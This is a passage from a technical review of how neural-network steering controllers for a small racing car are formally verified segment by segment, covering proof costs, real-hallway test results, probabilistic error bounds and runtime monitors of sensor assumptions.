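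The theorem's definitions treat the controller as a function of the current scan alone, which does not quite fit a predictor with memory. Counting the remembered mode as part of the state would fix this, and the automaton that Ivanov and colleagues give to Flow* does have extra modes for it. But the proof for each segment must then also cover every remembered mode the car can have when it enters the segment, and the published boxes specify only position, heading and speed.

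### Finding the boxes

Choosing pre- and post-regions by hand is difficult because enlarging one region usually means enlarging others. The researchers therefore use an algorithm to propose them from two kinds of simulation example. An *unsafe example* is a state from which the car hits a wall, so no pre-region may contain it. An *implication example* is a pair of states where the car reaches the second from the first by driving through a segment or changing mode. If a region contains the first state, the next region must contain the second.

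The algorithm starts with the smallest boxes allowed and enlarges them only when an implication example requires it. Suppose only the distance from the left wall mattered, and the car always started 75 cm from it. If a simulated run from 75 cm ends at 80, the post-region must contain 80, and so must the next pre-region, which now runs from 75 to 80. If a run from 80 then ends at 82, the box must extend to 82. If a run from 82 also ends at 82, the box stops growing. But if every run ended 5 cm further right than it began, the boxes would grow until they contained an unsafe example, and the search would fail.

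Each implication example can force at most one enlargement, so the algorithm always finishes. It returns the smallest boxes that fit the examples or reports that no boxes fit. Simulations from the new boxes then supply more examples, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds.

Boxes that fit all the examples may still be wrong, so Verisig has to prove the segment condition for them. If the search or the proof fails, the researchers change the rewards or the initial boxes and train again. They needed three or four attempts with different reward functions before a controller passed. The method does not guarantee that any attempt will succeed, and people must choose the new rewards.

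### How modular the proof is

Once the five kinds of segment have been proved, a new track made from them needs no further proofs. Changing the controller may require new ones, because the segment condition, although it concerns a single mode, is a property of the whole controller, as Ivanov and colleagues remark. The mode predictor can be wrong, so the proof for a right turn has to allow for the steering network of any mode that the predictor might choose there. They verify left and right turns separately for the same reason. The steering networks are mirror images, but the mode predictor may not be symmetric.

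Adding a sixth kind of segment, such as an S-bend, would therefore mean rerunning all the existing segment proofs, even if the old steering networks stayed the same. The network $\mu_{\text{new}}$ would need a sixth possible output, and retraining it could change its predictions in the five old kinds of segment. The exit detectors would also need retraining, to recognise the beginning of an S-bend. Rechecking the joins would take little work, and the boxes could stay the same if the car also entered and left the S-bend through them.

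The proof becomes fully modular in a version that Ivanov and colleagues study, where the controller receives the car's true mode and state instead of laser readings. The proof for each kind of segment then involves only the steering network for that kind, so adding a sixth kind of segment would leave the other five proofs unchanged.

### Other ways of dividing the proof

An older approach divides the system into its components. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe a car that must stop at red lights. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that the car stops within three seconds if the network reports red. The contract for the network is that it labels every image close enough to a known picture of a red light as "red". Together the contracts imply that the car stops, and each can be proved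 with a different tool. But the network's contract holds only near the known pictures, and Păsăreanu and colleagues write that finding suitable contracts is typically difficult manual work. Ivanov and colleagues consider it essentially as hard as finding an invariant.

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use an invariant and divide the proof for a single time step in two. The parts are joined by an intermediate condition, the *bridge*, that links states to commands. A network verifier proves that in every state of the invariant, the network's command satisfies the bridge. A general-purpose logic solver then proves that every command satisfying the bridge keeps the system inside the invariant. They tested this on a point moving through a simple two-dimensional maze. The solver alone took about a minute for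 the smallest network and more than an hour for those with over 56 neurons in each of two layers. The divided proof took less than six seconds even with 1,024 neurons per layer, and it holds for unlimited time. However, the user has to supply the invariant, and the maze has only two state variables and very simple equations of motion.

In the racing-car proof, the track determines which segment comes next. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) uses an algorithm to choose the order. The algorithm takes several trained controllers, each of which steers a drone towards one region, and a task such as "visit regions 1 and 2 while avoiding 3 and 4", then searches for a sequence of controllers that provably completes the task. It passes the set computed at the end of each stage to the next, so the error carries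 over. The proof covers only the sequence the algorithm finds, but the method doesn't need pre- and post-regions that fit every possible order. In one test, it proved a task with two stages of three time steps each.

One can also split the network itself. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), by Duong, Shriver and colleagues, presents CoVeNN, a tool that breaks the verification of a large network into a series of smaller problems. In their slides, Duong and colleagues give as their reason that networks are growing faster than the memory of the graphics processors that verifiers run on. In tests on 140 properties of seven networks, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many properties as the leading verifiers. It deals with networks in isolation, so it would not replace the proof for a segment.

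Alur, one of the authors of the 2021 paper, has since worked on a version with probabilities. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measure how often a network misjudges the car's state in each kind of segment, and calculate the risk of a crash or of running out of time. Suppose a condition $\varphi$ on the car's likely states holds again after every segment the car completes, and the risk in each segment is at most $\varepsilon$. Then for $k$ segments in any order, the total risk is at most

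$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

If $\varepsilon = 0$, the total stays at zero for a track of any length, as in the 2021 theorem, but for any larger value the bound approaches 1 as the track gets longer. For a simplified simulated car, the smallest $\varepsilon$ Watson and colleagues found was 0.74, or 0.13 on tracks without left turns. With $\varepsilon = 0.13$, the bound is already 75 per cent after ten segments. They warn against taking these numbers literally, because the model is coarse and the bound is not tight. The method can handle networks of any size, since it uses only their error rates. But the racing-car example assumes a perfect mode predictor, so it does not deal with the component that makes the 2021 proof less modular.

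Weimer's own work on composition concerns monitors rather than controllers. *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2020), which Weimer and Lee co-wrote, analyses monitoring systems built from several unreliable detectors. It is easy to confuse with the compositional paper on controllers because both were presented at EMSOFT, a year apart, with the monitoring paper first.

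All this work still needs an argument that connects the separate proofs. Ivanov and colleagues connect them with a written proof of Theorem 3.9, which a reader has to check and match to Verisig's output. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt and colleagues (2026) instead used a general-purpose theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove a result about a system with a neural controller. They believe it is the first such result and say that only a compositional approach made it feasible.

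## What was computed and tested on the racing car

Researchers verified controllers for the racing car in two studies, the first covering a single right turn and the second covering whole tracks. They drove the real car only in the first study.

### One right turn

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues trained 16 neural networks to drive a racing car through one right turn. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. Twelve took 21 laser rays as input, two took 41 and two took 61.

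The controllers were trained with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. DDPG trains one network to steer and a second, the critic, to estimate how much reward the steering will bring. TD3 is a later variant with two critics, which makes training more stable. A network received 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. Outside the turn it also lost $0.05\,\delta^2$ points for a steering angle of $\delta$ degrees, so at the full 15 degrees it lost 11.25 points, more than it received for the step. This penalty was meant to encourage smooth steering, which is easier to verify.

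The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide. The researchers cut this strip into 5 mm slices and ran Verisig on each. If the proof failed, they tried slices of 2 mm and then 1 mm, and gave up after ten hours on the narrowest. Seven of the twelve 21-ray networks passed, five trained with TD3 and two with DDPG. The other four DDPG networks failed at every width, and the software crashed on the sixth TD3 network. With 41 rays, the smaller network passed on 98 of 100 slices, and the other two were still running after 24 hours. The larger 41-ray network and both 61-ray networks failed. Verisig could therefore handle only about 40 rays, while a full scan has 1,081.

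Verifying a slice took between 1 and 2.4 hours on average with 21 LiDAR rays, and 3.3 hours with 41. The neural network accounted for only 5 to 12 per cent of that time, and the plant, especially its LiDAR model, accounted for the rest. Larger networks did not always take longer. The two TD3 networks with 128 neurons per layer took 1.0 and 1.7 hours per slice, while the three with 64 took between 1.3 and 2.4.

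The LiDAR model takes a lot of computation to verify because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and Verisig must follow both cases. If the computed set leaves the direction of the corner uncertain by one degree, usually none of the 21 rays falls within that degree, because they are 11.5 degrees apart. In a full scan, about four rays would. With two possible walls each, four rays give up to 16 combinations, and each of these can split again at the next scan, a tenth of a second later. In the 21-ray proofs, Verisig had to follow only 1.2 to 2.8 paths on average.

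Ivanov and colleagues concluded that the method needed a better way to handle many rays. One suggestion was to use the structure of the environment, so that "verifying long traces may not be required". The 2021 compositional paper, by a different team, takes a similar approach.

### Twelve controllers in a real hallway

The researchers then tested the twelve 21-ray networks on the real car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modeled one. Each network drove the car for ten seven-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten more with nothing covered. When a laser ray is reflected away from the sensor, the reading is the same as if there were no wall. The model does not include such readings. This omission is one source of the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a system behaves in its model and in the world.

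The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with the surfaces covered and in 76 of 120 with nothing covered. Ivanov and colleagues report that LiDAR faults caused the crashes even in the covered hallway, because they could not eliminate every reflection.

They conclude from the covered runs that the verification result is "strongly correlated with safe performance". They do not compare the verified networks with the others, but the following counts, calculated from their two tables of results, allow that comparison.

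| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, nothing covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 verified, TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 2 verified, DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| **All 7 verified** | **64 of 70 (91%)** | **47 of 70 (67%)** |
| 1 unverified, TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 unverified, DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| **All 5 unverified** | **45 of 50 (90%)** | **29 of 50 (58%)** |

In the covered hallway, the verified and unverified controllers drove almost equally safely. These runs support only the weaker claim that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate when nothing reflects, and that verified controllers then usually drive safely.

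In the uncovered hallway, the verified networks were safe in 67 per cent of runs and the unverified ones in 58 per cent. The training algorithm explains this difference. TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG networks in 22 of 60, and most of the verified networks were TD3 networks. Among the DDPG networks, the two verified ones did worse than the four unverified ones, with 2 safe runs out of 20 compared with 20 out of 40.

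The samples are small. A network that crashes in one run out of ten will still complete ten runs without a crash about a third of the time. An unverified network may also be safe, since a proof can fail because the computed set is too large, and for one network it failed because the verification software crashed. The crashes of verified networks are more informative, because these networks were proved never to bring the car in the model within 30 cm of a wall, yet in the covered hallway the real car hit a wall in 6 of 70 runs. The theorem about the model can still be true, but its assumption about the laser readings did not hold in those runs.

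Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation by deleting five rays at random near the turn. Of the four networks they show, the two DDPG networks stayed safe in 24 and 51 per cent of the simulated runs, and the two TD3 networks in 75 and 83 per cent. In the uncovered hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten, so the simulation ranked them in roughly the same order. The researchers could not train a network that handled missing rays, and they left this as an open problem.

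### Learning a whole track

In the 2021 compositional paper, Ivanov and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, with the same car model and 21 rays. They first tested whether dividing the track into segments helps with training. For comparison, they trained single networks with two layers of 64, 128 or 256 neurons to drive the whole of one test track, training each size five times. None safely completed a lap, while the compositional controller drove this track and two others.

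Its two steering networks were no larger than the smallest of the single networks. The main text lists 64 neurons per layer for them, but an appendix lists 32. Training each one took 200,000 simulated steps, or about 15 minutes.

The comparison favours the compositional controller because its training curve includes only the steps for the steering networks and not those for the mode predictor, which the researchers had trained beforehand. They acknowledge that a larger single network or a different reward might have worked, and they needed several tries at the reward for the compositional controller. The result is therefore evidence that short tasks are easier to learn, but it does not show that a single network can't learn the track.

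### What the segment proofs cost

The proofs for the four turns took far more computing than the training. Each proof had 1,000 verification instances, which the researchers ran on an 80-core machine.

| Turn | Hours per instance (1,000 instances) | Hours per instance if the car switches segment instantly (20 instances) |
|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 5.80 | 2.18 |
| 90° left | 7.08 | 2.38 |
| 120° right | 12.22 | 2.97 |
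| 120° left | 11.41 | 2.87 |

Multiplying out the first column gives about 36,500 hours on a single core, or 19 days on all 80 cores. The sharp turns are harder because they have a larger open space, where more rays can reach different walls, and because the car has to steer more abruptly. Some instances split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. The neural networks again took only about 5 per cent of the time.

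Most of the computation is needed because of the delay of up to a tenth of a second before the controller's next command, during which the car may travel 24 cm past the line. The proof must cover every position in that stretch as well as every position across the corridor, so the starting set becomes a rectangle instead of a line. If the car switched at exactly the right moment, 20 instances per turn would be enough, and all four turns together would take about 210 hours, which is about 1/175 of the work needed with the delay.

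Without the delay, the 90-degree right turn takes about 44 hours to verify. This is similar to the earlier study, where verifying a 21-ray TD3 network took between 42 and 96 hours for its 40 slices. Dividing the track into segments therefore did not make a single turn much faster to verify, but it lets the researchers verify each kind of turn only once, however long the track is.

LiDAR also adds a lot of computing time. When the controller instead receives the car's true mode and state, each instance takes four to five minutes, and 24 instances cover a turn. Each instance covers a rectangle of 5 by 6 centimetres, compared with a 5-millimetre square in the LiDAR version. The whole proof, including straights, takes about four hours in total, even though its starting region is wider, at 30 centimetres across the corridor instead of 8. This version needs no separate proof for left turns, because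 without a mode predictor they are exact mirror images of right turns.

### Straights of any length

A straight can be any length above some minimum, so no single run of Verisig can cover all straights. Ivanov and colleagues use induction instead.

The obvious method would be to find an invariant, here a box of positions across the corridor, headings and speeds. This fails for a simple reason. If the car is at the right-hand edge of the box and points slightly to the right, it leaves the box as soon as it moves, even though the controller soon steers it back. The researchers therefore use two boxes, a smaller one inside a larger one, and prove two statements:

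1. From every state in which the car can enter the straight, it safely reaches the smaller box before the end of the shortest permitted straight.
2. From every state in the smaller box, the car returns to that box after some number of steps. In the meantime it never leaves the larger box, and it moves forward by at least a fixed distance.

The first statement is the base case and the second is the induction step. Applying the second repeatedly shows that the car stays in the larger box for as long as the straight continues. Since the car moves forward every time, it must eventually reach the end while still inside that box, which is the post-region without the position along the corridor. Verifying the first statement took 20 instances of just under an hour each, and verifying the second took one instance of about two and a half minutes.

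One run is enough for the second statement because the laser readings on a straight do not depend on how far the car has travelled along it, which holds only if no corner is within the LiDAR's range. The segment proofs make a similar assumption, that every reading depends on the current segment alone. The published boxes let a reader check this assumption at a join after a 90-degree right turn.

The assumption holds, though with only a few centimetres to spare at the front, where the next corner stays just out of range until the car has crossed the line. The rays point at most 115 degrees away from the heading, so when the car is in the middle of the corridor, they meet a side wall no more than about 40 cm behind it. The old segment ends with 6.5 metres of straight corridor, so that wall continues across the join. The assumption also holds before a 120-degree turn if the corner there is equally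 far away, as the 5-metre labels in the paper's drawing suggest.

### Allowing for mistakes in perception

The 2021 proofs use the same kind of LiDAR model as the racing-car study, with no reflected rays. Later researchers have tried to measure a perception system's errors instead of assuming that its sensor works perfectly.

Watson and colleagues first tabulate how often the network mistakes each possible state for each of the others. From this table and the car's movements, they calculate the probability of going from any state to any other in one step. Applying these probabilities step after step gives the risk for a whole segment.

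Watson and colleagues make a separate table for each condition, which can greatly change the calculated risk. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. It classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. They calculated the risk that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps, assuming that it very probably starts in the middle, facing forward. The risk was at most 3 per cent if both stretches were bright and 55 per cent if both were dark. A single table for all the images gave 31 per cent, which is far too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

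For a simulated F1Tenth car (a newer spelling of F1/10) on a coarse grid, the risk over four segments was at most 7 per cent for right turns, 34 per cent for left turns and zero for straights. A designer might therefore accept the car on a clockwise loop but not on an anticlockwise one. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the current condition and the car's state on the grid, not on earlier errors. This may not hold in the real hallway, where a reflective surface could spoil many scans in a row.

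*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, including Ivanov, 2025) combines measured errors with reachable sets. It uses *conformal prediction*, which turns recorded errors into a bound for the next one. With 99 recorded errors, for example, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest, provided it comes from the same source. The reachability tool then allows the perception error to take any value within the bound.

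The error bound must hold at every step of a run, and the simplest way to ensure this is to require more confidence at each step. For 95 per cent confidence over the 70 commands of a seven-second run, each step must reach 99.93 per cent, which requires at least 1,399 recorded runs and gives very loose bounds. Geng and colleagues instead divide the states into regions and find a bound for each, because errors often depend on where the car is and which way it faces. LiDAR rays, for instance, may reflect only at certain angles. On a simulated Mountain Car and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this gave much smaller reachable sets than a method whose bounds vary with time. But the racing car used a conventional controller rather than a neural network. The guarantee is also statistical, and applies only to runs with the same mix of starting positions and sensor errors as the recorded ones.

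### Checking the model during the drive

One can also keep the proof unchanged and check during the drive whether its assumptions still hold. Weimer worked on a tool for this called ModelGuard, which Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues (2021) tested on laser scans from the racing-car study. ModelGuard searches for a position and heading at which the LiDAR model would produce the same readings as the scan, within a set tolerance, and the scan is consistent with the model if it finds one.

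ModelGuard searches by trying random positions. A single match settles the matter, but a failure to find one does not, because the right position may be among those it has not tried. It therefore uses a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how quickly the readings can change as the car's position and heading change. If the readings at one position miss the scan by $m$ and the tolerance is $\epsilon$, then no position or heading within

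$$\frac{m - \epsilon}{L}$$

of it can match either. The share of all positions and headings that ModelGuard rules out in this way is its confidence that the scan is inconsistent.

Of 88 real scans, 55 were consistent with the model. The test was lenient because Carpenter and colleagues ignored the four worst of the 21 rays in each scan to allow for missing readings. The average confidence that the other 33 scans were inconsistent was only about 60 per cent.

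Confidence grows slowly because the constant is large. With the published values, $L = 64$ and $\epsilon = 0.1948$, a miss of 0.5 rules out only about 5 mm in each direction and a similarly small range of headings. ModelGuard would need over 50 million such samples to cover the hallway, or nearly ten minutes of computing for one scan. Finding a match usually takes less than half a second, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest treating a scan as suspicious if no match turns up quickly.

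They tried this idea on recordings of four runs, two of which ended in a crash. An alarm that went off when more than two thirds of the scans in the last second were inconsistent would have given three seconds' warning of a crash, which is a long time for a car moving at 2.4 metres a second. Four recordings are too few to show how often such an alarm would miss a crash or go off for no reason. A faulty scan can also pass the test if it matches another position in the hallway.

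The proof applies only if the scan matches the model well and the car is in a state that the proof covers. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability of each condition separately, using ModelGuard for the first, and combine the two. The simplest way is to multiply them, so 90 per cent and 80 per cent give 72 per cent. They tested the method in simulation on Mountain Car and an underwater vehicle. They scored each monitor by how often it rated a safe moment higher than an unsafe one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. On Mountain Car the product scored 78 per cent, and the separate monitors scored 70 and 67. On the underwater vehicle the product scored 82 per cent, and the better of the separate monitors scored 80.

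Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that unfamiliar sensor readings are a poor reason for an alarm, because a controller often copes with them. Their monitor predicts the car's path and raises an alarm if a collision seems likely. It also adjusts its margin of error as it goes. If $\delta$ is the share of wrong predictions it may make, it updates a working value $\delta_t$ after each prediction:

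$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the true value fell outside the predicted range and 0 if not, and $\gamma$ sets how fast $\delta_t$ adjusts. A smaller $\delta_t$ means a wider range. With $\delta = 0.05$, one miss lowers $\delta_t$ by as much as 19 correct predictions raise it, so in the long run about one prediction in 20 is wrong, even if conditions change. This long-run rate doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction is correct, and a miss could come just before a crash. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the car's true state and the position of every obstacle, which the racing car in the hallway had to work out from its faulty LiDAR.
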